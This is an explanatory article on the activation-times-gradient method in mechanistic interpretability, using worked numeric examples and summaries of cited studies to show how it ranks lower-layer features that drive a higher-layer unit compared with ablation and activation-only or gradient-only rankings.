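# How activation times gradient finds the lower-layer features that drive a higher-layer unit

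## What it means to explain one unit by the layer below

Activation times gradient is a method for explaining why one unit in a neural network responded to a particular input. It scores each unit in an earlier layer by multiplying the unit's activation by a gradient, then ranks the units by score. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to explain what a network does in terms of its internal computations.

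### Units, weights and activations

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer is a list of numbers that the network computes from the layer before it, and a *unit* is one entry in that list. A unit has a *weight* for every lower unit that feeds into it, plus one constant of its own, the *bias*. The network multiplies each incoming value by its weight, adds up the results and adds the bias. This sum is the unit's *pre-activation*. A fixed nonlinear function then turns the pre-activation into the unit's *activation*, the value that the next layer receives. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. For a unit with incoming activations a_i, weights w_i and bias b:

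h = b + Σ w_i a_i  y = max(0, h)

Here h is the pre-activation and y is the activation. A unit "fires" when y is above zero. The weights and biases stay fixed after training, so only the activations vary from one input to the next.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that without the nonlinear step, any stack of layers that compute weighted sums reduces to a single weighted sum. Such a network could not draw a curved boundary between two classes, but it would be easy to explain, because each lower unit would have one fixed effect on each higher unit, whatever the input. With ReLU, the effect depends on which units fire.

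A hypothetical unit that fires on dog heads has a bias of −0.5 and receives input from four units: a floppy-ear detector (weight 1.5), a snout detector (weight 2), a collar detector (weight 4) and a car-wheel detector (weight −1). On a photograph of a dog beside a car, their activations are 2, 1, 0 and 1. The pre-activation is −0.5 + 3 + 2 + 0 − 1 = 3.5, and since this is positive, the activation is also 3.5.

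An image network runs the same detectors at every position in the picture, so *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an interactive article, presents a layer as a cube. Two axes give the position, the third gives the detector (the *channel*), and each cell holds the activation of one neuron. Most language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running total called the residual stream. Researchers usually use "neurons" in a language model to mean the units inside the MLPs.

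Not all language models use ReLU. In the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, an MLP neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other, so its activation can be negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore count each such neuron as two features, one for each sign.

### Gradients and backpropagation

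A gradient is the change in one quantity per small change in another, with the other inputs to the calculation held still. Raise the floppy-ear activation in the example from 2 to 2.1 and the dog-head unit goes from 3.5 to 3.65. The ratio is 0.15 / 0.1 = 1.5, which is just the weight. For a unit in the very next layer this always holds while the unit fires. If its pre-activation is below zero, a small nudge leaves it at zero, and the gradient is zero too. (Exactly at zero the ReLU function has a corner and no derivative; software picks a value by convention.)

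When the higher unit sits several layers up, a nudge to a lower-layer feature reaches it through every unit in between. With one ReLU layer between them, the gradient of the higher unit, provided it fires, is

∂y/∂a_i = Σ_j v_j · g_j · w_ji

where w_ji is the weight from the lower-layer feature i to the middle unit j, v_j is the weight from j to the higher unit, and g_j is 1 if the middle unit fires on this input and 0 if it does not. The weights are constants but the g_j are not, so the same pair of units can have a large positive gradient on one input and a negative one on the next.

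Backpropagation computes all of these gradients together. After a forward pass (the ordinary run from input to output), it starts at the higher unit, whose gradient with respect to itself is 1, and works down one layer at a time. For each unit, it adds up the gradients already found in the layer above, each multiplied by the connecting weight and the slope of the upper unit's nonlinear function. Because each layer reuses the results from the layer above, one backward pass gives the gradient of the higher unit with respect to every unit below it. The usual starting point is the error that training is meant to reduce, but any single number in the network works, including the activation of one hidden unit. Researchers compute these gradients with standard software. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses one ordinary backward pass in PyTorch, a widely used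 programming library.

### Neurons and learned features

An explanation of one unit in terms of others is only as clear as our understanding of those others, and many neurons are hard to interpret. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a neuron in an image network that activates on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A unit like this, which responds to several unrelated things, is called *polysemantic*. If we learned that it helped the dog-head unit fire, we still wouldn't know whether the network had detected something catlike or something carlike.

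The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in activation space. This works only if the features are rare, because overlapping features would interfere if they were often present together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows the effect in small networks with artificial features. When each feature was present at least about half the time, every feature got its own neuron. When the features were somewhat rarer, the three most important ones kept their own neurons, while the next three shared two neurons in a kind of binary code. Real models seem to have the same mixture. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), most neurons in modern transformers are polysemantic, but the same layer can also contain neurons with a single meaning.

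Researchers have responded by learning new units from the old ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) does this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary. A penalty during training pushes most of the coefficients in that sum to zero. Each direction is a learned feature, and its coefficient on a given input is that feature's activation.

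A transcoder has nearly the same design as an SAE, but it takes an MLP layer's input and learns to reproduce that layer's output (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). It therefore imitates the layer's computation with a few active features at a time, whereas an SAE re-describes activations that the network has already computed.

Researchers disagree about whether learned features are always the better choice. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model write a description of each unit and then predict the unit's activations from that description. Learned features scored well above neurons and other directions in early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the last layer. More recent results are more favourable to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues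 (2026) found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's subject-verb agreement behaviour, which is similar to the number of SAE features needed. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders and found that many features closely match a single neuron of the original network. In late layers of many of these models, such features account for over half of all feature activations.

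Neurons can still be polysemantic. In the same study, they were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their very highest activations, but noticeably harder over their full range. The transcoder did much better on narrow concepts. For 75.6% of the two-word phrases tested, the best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the phrase, while the figure for neurons was close to zero. Either kind of unit can serve as a lower-layer feature in an explanation, and the gradient is calculated the same way for both.

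### Which question the method answers

Explaining a higher-layer unit by the layer below means finding which lower-layer features made it fire on a given input. Cunningham and colleagues studied a learned feature in the last layer of a small language model that is active inside parentheses and makes the model more likely to predict a closing one. They asked which features one layer down had activated it, which features had activated those, and so on back through the network.

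Similar questions about the same unit have different answers. One is which pixels or words mattered. For images, the usual answer is a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that most affected the result. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* objects that a pixel's meaning is entangled with that of its neighbours and is far removed from concepts such as a breed of dog. The article instead applies the same kind of scoring to hidden layers, to show whether a floppy ear at a certain position counted towards "labrador retriever". For the parenthesis feature, a word-level answer might well be the opening parenthesis a few tokens earlier, which would be true but wouldn't show what the network had computed in between.

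Another question is what the unit responds to in general. Researchers usually approach it by collecting the inputs that activate the unit most, or by generating an image that does so. Explaining the unit's activation on one input does not answer this question. In a hypothetical example from Dunefsky and colleagues, an experiment on one input shows that a feature for Polish surnames caused a later feature to fire. The experiment does not show whether a feature for English surnames could also cause the later feature to fire, or whether the later feature ever stays inactive when the Polish-surname feature is active. Conversely, knowing that a unit generally fires on surnames is not enough to identify which lower-layer feature activated it in a particular sentence.

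A third question is what effects the unit has. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the probability the model gave to a following "s". This result is about the feature's effects, and finding what makes the feature fire requires a separate investigation.

### Ablation, the direct answer

The obvious way to find out whether a lower-layer feature made a unit fire is to take the feature away and look. This is *ablation*. Run the network on the input and record the higher unit's activation. Then set one lower-layer feature to zero, recompute the layers above it, and record the higher unit again. The difference is the effect of that feature. For the invented dog-head unit, which starts at 3.5, the results are these:

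| Lower-layer feature | Activation | Weight | Higher unit after ablation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −3 |
| Snout | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −2 |
| Collar | 0 | 4 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Car wheel | 1 | −1 | 4.5 | +1 |

The ear detector accounts for most of the unit's activation. The collar detector has the largest weight, but the photograph contains no collar, so removing that detector changes nothing. The car wheel detector was reducing the unit's activation.

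To trace their parenthesis feature to the previous layer, Cunningham and colleagues found its highest activation in their data, M, and sampled 20 contexts in which its activation was between M/2 and M. They then reran the model with each previous-layer feature removed in turn, and ranked those features by how much the parenthesis feature's activation dropped.

A unit can also be set to values other than zero. Arora and colleagues mostly use its average over a dataset, because a zero can put the network in a state that it never reaches on real inputs. Activation patching, a related procedure, takes the replacement from a run on a contrasting prompt. Each choice compares the actual input with a different alternative, so the measured effects can differ.

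All of these methods take a lot of computation, because each lower-layer feature needs its own forward pass. With a dictionary of 2,000 features and 20 contexts, explaining one unit by one layer takes 40,000 runs. Each run can begin at the altered layer and stop at the higher unit, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of runs. Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, has 239,616 MLP neurons by the count in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Arora and colleagues count a neuron as a separate candidate at each token position, which would give a twenty-token prompt almost 4.8 million candidates. For the largest models, the number is possibly in the billions, according to *AtP* (2024).

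Sparse features reduce the number of runs somewhat, since ablating a feature that is already at zero changes nothing, but they still leave too many. In the Gemma-2-2B experiments of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, about 10,700 to 31,100 SAE features per example changed their activation between the two prompts being compared, and an exact measurement would need a run for each.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed both methods on the larger Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 MLP neurons in each layer. Patching every neuron of one layer in turn took between 53 and 125 seconds per prompt, depending on the task. Estimating the same effects from gradients took about 0.3 seconds. They measured effects on the model's final output score and took replacement values from a second prompt, so the timings would not be exactly the same for ablating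 features below a hidden unit. Ablation would still be slower because it needs a run for every feature, while one backward pass from the higher unit estimates the effects of all of them.

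## Activation and dependence as two separate measures

One forward pass gives the activation of each lower-layer feature, which measures how strongly the feature is present on the input. One backward pass gives the gradient of the higher unit with respect to each feature, which is the higher unit's *dependence* on that feature. A feature can score high on one measure and near zero on the other, so its apparent importance depends on which one is used.

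The two numbers can differ because a feature's activation is the result of the layers below it, while the dependence comes from the layers above. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) describes this with two terms from neuroscience, a neuron's *receptive field*, which is its sensitivity to the input, and its *projective field*, which is its effect on what comes after it. Recording when a neuron fires provides information only about its receptive field.

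### An example with four features

Suppose four lower-layer features, A, B, C and D, feed into a higher unit with a bias of −0.2. On one input, their values are these:

| Lower-layer feature | Activation | Weight into the higher unit | Rank by activation | Rank by dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 2 | −0.5 | 2 | 4 |

The pre-activation comes to 0.7. Since this is positive, the unit fires with an activation of 0.7, and its dependence on each feature is just the weight. (If we rank dependence by size and ignore the sign, D moves ahead of A, but C and B stay at the top.)

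Ablation shows what is wrong with both rankings. Ranking by activation puts A first, but setting A to zero only lowers the higher unit from 0.7 to 0.3. Setting B to zero lowers the pre-activation to −0.8, so the unit stops firing. Yet B ranks third by activation, behind D, which suppresses the unit. Setting D to zero would raise the unit to 1.7.

Ranking the features by dependence puts C first, even though C is inactive and removing it changes nothing. The gradient is accurate, since raising C's activation from 0 to 0.1 would raise the higher unit's from 0.7 to 1.2, more than the same rise in any other feature would. But this shows what could have made the unit fire more strongly, and we wanted to know what made it fire. B is the only feature whose removal silences the unit. Ranking by activation or dependence alone doesn't put B first, but ranking by their product does.

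These failures come from the measures themselves, not from the numbers chosen. The lower layer's activations are the same whichever higher unit we want to explain, so if that layer feeds both a dog-head unit and a car-door unit, ranking by activation gives the same explanation for both. Ranking by dependence has the opposite problem. Between neighbouring layers, the ranking is the same for every input that makes the higher unit fire. Between layers further apart, the gradient varies with the input but still doesn't account for whether the feature itself is present.

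A feature's scale also affects its rank on each measure. In a ReLU network, we can multiply all of a feature's incoming weights and its bias by 10 and divide all its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the network's output for any input. Doing this to B gives it an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.3, so it now ranks first by activation. Scaling B the other way gives it an activation of 0.05 and a weight of 30, so it ranks first by dependence. B's role is the same in both cases. Comparing two features' activations, or their gradients, is therefore meaningful only if there is some reason to think the features share a scale.

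### Present or absent, used or unused

If we treat each measure as a yes-or-no question, a lower-layer feature can be in one of four positions with respect to a higher unit:

| | The higher unit depends on it | The higher unit hardly depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Present on this input** | B, which raises the unit, and D, which lowers it | A |
| **Absent from this input** | C | A feature with activation 0 and weight 0 |

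Only features in the top left cell can have had much effect on the higher unit by being active. Activation alone can't distinguish them from features like A, and dependence alone can't distinguish them from features like C. There are usually plenty of features like A, because networks detect many things that play no part in a given decision. With sparse autoencoders, most features are at zero on any one input, so many of them could be like C.

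The top left cell also includes features with opposite effects. D is present and the higher unit depends on it, but D lowers that unit's activation. A ReLU unit's activation can't be negative, so D's activation of 2 doesn't show the direction of its effect, which comes from the sign of the gradient.

Whether a feature is used depends on which higher unit we are considering. Feature A might be almost irrelevant to this unit and still be the main reason the unit next to it fires.

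### Active features with little effect in language models

In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a ranking by activation misses. They used SAE features from the ninth layer of Gemma 2 9B Instruct and questions from SQuAD, a dataset that pairs each question with a passage containing the answer. They kept only the questions the model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

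They then ranked the features twice, once by average activation over the prompt and once by the average of activation times gradient, using the gradient of the model's score for its own answer. They set the top features from each ranking to zero at every token and counted how often the model still gave exactly the right answer.

| Features removed | Correct after removing the top features by activation | Correct after removing the top features by activation times gradient |
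|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.79% | 80.45% |
| 10 | 91.81% | 51.21% |
| 20 | 85.47% | 39.48% |
| 30 | 75.42% | 37.80% |

When Shu and colleagues removed the model's ten most active features, its accuracy stayed above 90%. Removing the ten features with the highest scores for activation times gradient cut accuracy to about half. Removing the ten with the lowest positive scores left accuracy above 98%.

Activation was a poor guide to which features mattered most in this experiment, though it was still somewhat informative, since removing 30 highly active features made the model lose a quarter of its answers. The comparison concerns the model's final answer, so we can't infer from it how large the gap would be for a hidden unit in, say, the tenth layer. Researchers have also used activation times gradient to search for features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), they sorted GPT-2's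 features by this product and found one for profanity.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a related split between what makes a feature fire and what it does. They began by multiplying each feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's last layer into token scores. This gives a list of 20 tokens that the feature would promote if it acted on the output directly. They then gave each feature two scores:

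- The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature that are also on its list.
- The *output score* is the increase in the model's probability for the best-ranked token on the list, adjusted for its rank, when the feature is turned up sharply on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

Like dependence, the output score measures the effect of changing a feature and doesn't require the feature to be present beforehand. But the output score involves a large change, whereas a gradient describes the effect of a very small one.

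The researchers sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up by the right amount made the model write about a girl's messy hair.

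The network may still use early features that have low output scores, because the score only measures their effect on certain tokens in the final prediction. A unit in layer 9, for example, could depend heavily on the "primary" feature. Explaining that unit would require computing the dependence again, starting from the unit instead of the final prediction.

### Grouping neurons by activation, gradient or attribution

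Chris Olah and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2018 while working on a different problem. A layer of the image network they studied has tens of thousands of neurons, far too many for a person to look through. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, they combine the neurons into a few groups using matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers with a few patterns. Their table has a row for each position in the image and a column for each channel. They compute new groups for each image.

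The groups depend on which numbers go into the table. Olah and colleagues say the groups should describe activations to show what the network detected, gradients to show what would change its behaviour, and attributions to show what caused its present behaviour. Attributions in their article are activations multiplied by gradients.

The choice matters because standard factorization methods minimise squared error, so the largest numbers in the table affect the result most. In the four-feature example, a table of activations would give the most weight to A, and a table of gradients would give the most weight to C. Olah and colleagues based the groups they displayed on activations. Their factorization method allows no negative numbers in its patterns, which suits ReLU activations but is awkward for gradients and attributions, which can be negative.

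### Activations and contributions in ResNet-50

Melander and colleagues compared groupings based on activations with groupings based on contributions. They ran all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set through ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and computed the contribution of every hidden neuron in selected blocks of layers to an output of the network, usually the score of the class that the network rated highest. They did not try to explain hidden units, so the study shows how activation and contribution differ for a final decision, but not how much they differ between two hidden layers.

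Their standard measure was integrated gradients, which here averaged the gradient over ten steps between a reference and the actual input. They also tried activation times gradient, which they consider noisier. Under both measures, contributions were concentrated in fewer parts of the image than activations were. Integrated gradients took about 4.1 hours for the full image set, compared with 1.3 hours for a version of activation times gradient.

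Melander and colleagues added up each channel's contributions over all positions in the image to get one value per channel. For part of the analysis, they added up the positive and negative contributions separately. A channel can help at one position and hurt at another, and a single sum can hide this. If an edge detector contributes +5 on the dog and −5 on the background, its net contribution is zero, although it affected the result in both places. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions tended to have large negative ones too. This correlation weakened with depth, so later channels were more likely to have contributions mostly of one sign. The researchers suggest that early channels detect edges and textures that are strongly correlated across an image, and that the network needs contributions of both signs to remove those correlations.

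They also measured how unevenly each quantity was spread over the channels, on a scale from 0 (equal across all channels) to 1 (all in one channel). Contributions were more uneven than activations at every layer, and they became more uneven with depth. In other words, many channels were active on a typical image, but only a small share of them did much to determine the class.

To group the channels, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the channels' positive contributions and, for comparison, trained others on their activations. The autoencoders produced *modes*, which are groups of channels that tend to act together. Both kinds of autoencoder reproduced their data about equally well, explaining on average 85% of the variance in contributions and 84% in activations. The contribution modes matched ImageNet classes more closely than the activation modes did, especially in the intermediate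 layers. Some of this advantage may arise because the gradient is computed from the winning class's score, so the contributions carry information about which class won.

The ablation results are better evidence. For each class, the researchers took the mode that best matched it and removed that mode's most heavily weighted channels from the network. Contribution modes identified the channels needed to recognise the class more reliably than activation modes did, and with contribution modes the researchers had to remove fewer channels before the network stopped recognising the class. For the class "black widow", they used the two best-matching contribution modes. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected.

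The clearest separation between activation and contribution came from a second network, the vision transformer ViT-B. In its residual stream, activation modes matched the image classes better than contribution modes did. But in the deeper half of the network, removing the channels of an activation mode hurt other classes more than the class it matched, while removing the channels of a contribution mode mainly hurt the intended class. The samples were small, with ten classes and ten images per class in each of six trials. Melander and colleagues think that the most active channels in late layers may reduce the network's response to the class they represent, much as inhibitory neurons in the brain can carry information about a visual feature while suppressing the response to it. Such channels would be like D in the four-feature example, with a high activation and a negative effect.

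## Multiplying activation by gradient

The *contribution* of a lower-layer feature to a higher unit is the feature's activation multiplied by the higher unit's dependence on it:

c_i = a_i × ∂y/∂a_i

Here a_i is the activation of feature i on the input and y is the activation of the higher unit. The product is zero if either factor is zero, so a feature scores highly only if it is active and y is sensitive to it. A positive contribution means the feature raised y, and a negative one means it lowered y.

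When the features are the network's inputs, such as pixels, researchers usually call this product gradient × input. In *Not Just A Black Box* (2016), Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues found that multiplying the gradient by the pixel values made saliency maps substantially better. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) observes that many papers measure a hidden unit's importance by its activation or by its activation times the gradient.

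### The terms of a weighted sum

Between neighbouring layers the product has a simple meaning. The higher unit's pre-activation is h = b + Σ w_i a_i, and its gradient with respect to a_i is the weight w_i. The contribution of feature i to the pre-activation is therefore w_i a_i, which is exactly the amount the feature adds to the sum. Adding up all the contributions gives

Σ c_i = h − b

with no approximation. In the four-feature example, A contributes 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, B contributes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, C contributes 0 × 5 = 0 and D contributes 2 × (−0.5) = −1.0. These add up to 0.9, and the bias of −0.2 brings the total to the pre-activation of 0.7.

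B now ranks first. Its contribution is more than twice the pre-activation, because D cancels much of it. We can read contributions as percentages of the total only when they all have the same sign.

The bias belongs to no feature, so it stays outside the list. When the two layers are further apart, more is left over. With one ReLU layer in between, the contributions to the pre-activation add up to

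Σ c_i = h − b − Σ_j v_j g_j b_j

where b_j is the bias of middle unit j, v_j is its weight into the higher unit, and g_j is 1 if the middle unit fires and 0 if it doesn't. The biases of all the middle units that fire are now missing from the total as well. In a ReLU network with no biases, the contributions from any complete layer would add up to the whole pre-activation.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up a unit's activation in another way but gets the same numbers. It starts with the higher unit's activation and shares it among the units below in proportion to their terms in the weighted sum, then repeats this one layer further down. In the example, A receives 0.4/0.7 of 0.7, which is 0.4. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that over several layers the activations of the units in between cancel out, leaving the lower unit's activation times the gradient, provided the bias also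 receives its share. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) add in *A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the equivalence holds for this version of LRP if ReLU is the only nonlinear function in the network.

### An estimate of the effect of removal

The same formula comes out of asking what would happen if we removed the feature. Hold all the other features at their current values and let f(a_i) be the higher unit's activation as a function of feature i alone. If we follow the slope at the current value in a straight line back to zero, we get a first-order Taylor estimate:

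f(0) ≈ f(a_i) − a_i × f′(a_i)

Rearranging this gives f(a_i) − f(0) ≈ c_i, so the contribution estimates how much the higher unit would fall if we ablated the feature. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) states this as a theorem, with zero as the reference. If we replace the feature's activation with r instead of zero, the estimate becomes (a_i − r) times the gradient. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda uses this form to compare two inputs and estimate the effect of every possible patch from two forward passes and one backward pass.

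Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, derived the estimate for a practical purpose. They wanted to shrink an image network by deleting the channels that mattered least to its training error. They also wrote out what the estimate omits, which is

f″(ξ) × a_i² / 2

for some value ξ between 0 and a_i. The omitted part grows with the curvature of the response and with the square of the activation, so strongly active features are the ones most at risk of a bad estimate. Molchanov and colleagues ignored it, mostly because it takes a lot of calculation, and partly because they expected it to be smaller in ReLU networks.

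For a ReLU unit and a feature in the layer just below, f is made of two straight pieces joined at a corner. The curvature is zero everywhere else, so the estimate is exact as long as removing the feature doesn't push the unit past the corner. Ablating the four features one at a time shows both cases:

| Feature removed | Contribution | Predicted activation of the higher unit | Actual activation |
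|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 1.5 | −0.8 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| D | −1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Removing B lowers the higher unit by 0.7, not by the predicted 1.5. As B falls from 0.5, the higher unit falls three times as fast and reaches zero when B is about 0.27. Lowering B further has no effect, but the formula applies the slope of 3 until B is zero.

This error is not always a disadvantage. Suppose two features contributed 1.5 and 0.9 to a unit with an activation of 0.7. Removing either one would silence the unit, so ablation would score them equally, even though one supplied much more of the input. The product would score them 1.5 and 0.9.

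Removing B lowers the pre-activation from 0.7 to −0.8, a drop of 1.5, which equals B's activation times gradient. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) shows that gradient × input, integrated gradients and deletion all give the same value for any linear readout. When these methods differ, the cause must be a nonlinear function between the feature and the number we want to explain.

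### Pre-activation or activation as the target

The backward pass can start from the higher unit's activation or from its pre-activation. Between neighbouring layers, Ancona and colleagues give the gradient of the activation as w_i × f′(h), where f′(h) is the slope of the unit's nonlinear function. That slope is the same for every lower-layer feature, so starting from the activation instead of the pre-activation multiplies every contribution by f′(h).

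When a ReLU unit fires, its slope is 1, so the scores are the same whether the target is the activation or the pre-activation. When the unit is silent, the slope is 0 and every contribution to its activation disappears, so we need the pre-activation to find out why it did not fire. Suppose D had an activation of 4 in the example instead of 2. The pre-activation would be −0.3 and the unit would stay silent. With the activation as the target, all four features would score zero. With the pre-activation as the target, the scores would be 0.4, 1.5, 0 and −2.0, showing that B was pushing the unit to fire and D outweighed it.

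The pre-activation is also the better target for functions that flatten out at the top, such as the sigmoid, whose output lies between 0 and 1. When a sigmoid unit's pre-activation is 6, its activation is 0.998, but the slope is only about 0.0025. Contributions to the activation would therefore be about 400 times smaller than contributions to the pre-activation, even though the unit is almost fully on. When a network ends in a sigmoid, Shrikumar and colleagues apply gradient × input to the weighted sum just before it.

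The activation has the advantage of being what the next layer receives. Removing B lowers the pre-activation by 1.5 but the activation by only 0.7. The smaller number is the right measure of how B affected the network's behaviour through this unit.

Using the pre-activation as the target removes the effect of the corner in the higher unit's own activation function, but inactive units in the layers between still block the gradient. This target also isn't available for the gated MLP neurons in Llama and similar models, which multiply two sums together and so have no single pre-activation. Arora and colleagues use the neuron's activation as the target when they score the connections between such neurons.

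### The procedure

To explain one unit on one input:

1. Run the network on the input and store the activations of the lower-layer features.
2. Choose the higher unit, including its position in the image or text, and decide whether to explain its activation or its pre-activation.
3. Backpropagate from that number alone. Its gradient starts at 1, the gradient of every other unit in its layer starts at 0, and the pass can stop once it reaches the lower layer.
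4. Multiply each feature's activation by its gradient.
5. Sort the features by the result.
6. Keep the top few.
7. Ablate the features that were kept and compare the changes in the higher unit with the predictions.

The third step differs most from how researchers first used these scores in pruning, where the target was the training error. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) took three pruning scores, including one based on activation times gradient, and replaced the training error with a single hidden feature. They used the scores to rank *kernels*, the small blocks of weights connecting one channel to another. They then kept the highest-scoring kernels, removed the rest, and checked whether the chosen feature still responded to images as before.

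In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) apply the formula to one neuron and the layer immediately below it. The backward pass covers only those two layers, so repeating it on the 100 images that activate the neuron most takes little compute. Dreyer and colleagues chose the product because it is efficient and amounts to a simple form of LRP in ReLU networks.

If the layers aren't neighbours, we also have to choose which routes to count. In a transformer, one neuron can affect a later one directly through the residual stream, or indirectly by changing neurons in the MLP layers between them. Arora and colleagues compute both the direct effect and the total effect, using a modified gradient that treats some of the model's nonlinear steps as fixed. They get the total effect by letting the gradient pass through the MLP layers in between, and the direct effect by blocking it there. On their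 subject-verb agreement task, connections selected by direct effect reproduced the model's behaviour better than those selected by total effect. This makes sense if the aim is to draw a diagram in which the middle neurons have their own connections, because total effects would count the same route more than once.

How to sort the features also depends on the purpose. Molchanov and colleagues ignored the sign because they wanted to delete whatever changed the training error least in either direction, and they report that this gave better accuracy than keeping the sign. To explain why a unit fired, we need the sign. Ranking the four features by absolute size would put D second, behind B, even though D lowered the unit's activation. A sensible compromise is to list the features that raised the activation separately from those that lowered it.

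The last step takes few runs because only a few features are left; checking the ten highest-scoring ones takes ten runs. Molchanov and colleagues call one-by-one ablation the "oracle", and in VGG-16, the network they pruned, it requires a separate evaluation for each of 4,224 channels.

Ancona and colleagues apply a more demanding check to a network's inputs. They remove features one at a time from either end of the ranking and measure the target after each removal. If the signs are right, removing features with positive scores should lower the target, and removing those with negative scores should raise it.

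Ablating the few top-ranked features can expose one that scored too high, but not one that scored too low, so a random sample of the discarded features is worth ablating too. If some of those have large effects, the ranking is unreliable for that unit.

### Rescaling, shifting and rotating the features

Rescaling a feature changes the ranking by activation and the ranking by dependence, but it doesn't change the product of activation and gradient. If we multiply B's activation by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, its contribution is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. If we rescale it the other way, the contribution is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5. The product also stays the same for units in more distant layers, because every path out of B goes through one of its outgoing weights, so the whole gradient changes by the same factor.

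In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's activation by a factor leaves the network's output unchanged if the neuron's outgoing weights are divided by the same factor. Each neuron can have its own factor, which *The Representation Theory of Neural Networks* (2020) notes can be any positive number. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) shows how this affects two pruning scores. If neurons are scored by the variance of their activations, the choice of factors can put them in any order. If that variance is multiplied by the squared size of the outgoing weights, the order stays the same for any choice of factors. This second score is similar in form to activation times gradient, squared and averaged over inputs.

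Shifting a feature, by contrast, can change its contribution. If we add 1 to C's activation and subtract 5 from the higher unit's bias, the unit still computes the same thing, but C's contribution goes from 0 to 5. The product uses zero as its baseline, so it only makes sense if zero activation means that the feature is absent. This is usually reasonable to assume for ReLU neurons and sparse autoencoder features.

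Shrikumar and colleagues point out a related problem with networks that take DNA sequences as input. Such a network has four inputs for each position in the sequence, one per base, and exactly one of the four is 1. Suppose the weights for the four bases at some position are 1, 2, 3 and 6. Subtracting 3 from each weight and adding 3 to the bias leaves the output the same for every sequence. But the first base's contribution changes from 1 to −2, so the base now appears to suppress the unit instead of activating it. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend always subtracting the average weight, which here is 3, so that each base is scored against the average of the four.

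Rotation raises a bigger question, about which features to use in the first place. We can describe the same layer with different axes by replacing A and B with two mixtures of them, P = (A + B)/√2 and Q = (A − B)/√2. The results are these:

| Feature | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| P | 3.18 | 2.19 | 6.98 |
| Q | 2.47 | −2.05 | −5.08 |

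Each pair of scores adds up to 1.9 because the total is the dot product of the activations and the gradient, which a rotation doesn't change. But the individual scores are very different. With A and B, two features helped the unit to fire and one of them contributed most of the total, while with P and Q, a strong cause and a strong suppressor almost cancelled out.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives a more extreme case, a small linear network with three hidden units. The network can be rewritten in rotated axes without changing its output. After the rotation, one direction has no effect on the output and another is inactive, so both have a contribution of zero. The entire contribution is then attributed to the third direction, which is an equal mixture of two of the original units.

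The arithmetic doesn't favor any set of axes, but the network's nonlinear function might. It acts on each neuron separately, which may encourage the network to line its features up with individual neurons. Researchers call such axes a *privileged basis*. Arora and colleagues suggest this explains a large difference they found in Llama 3.1 8B. To reproduce the model's subject-verb agreement, they needed about 100 times fewer units when they used the activations inside the MLPs than when they used the MLPs' outputs, which have no such function acting on each entry. They scored units with integrated gradients, but the choice of axes matters in the same way for activation times gradient. A short list of large contributions may therefore reflect a good choice of features as much as a simple mechanism.

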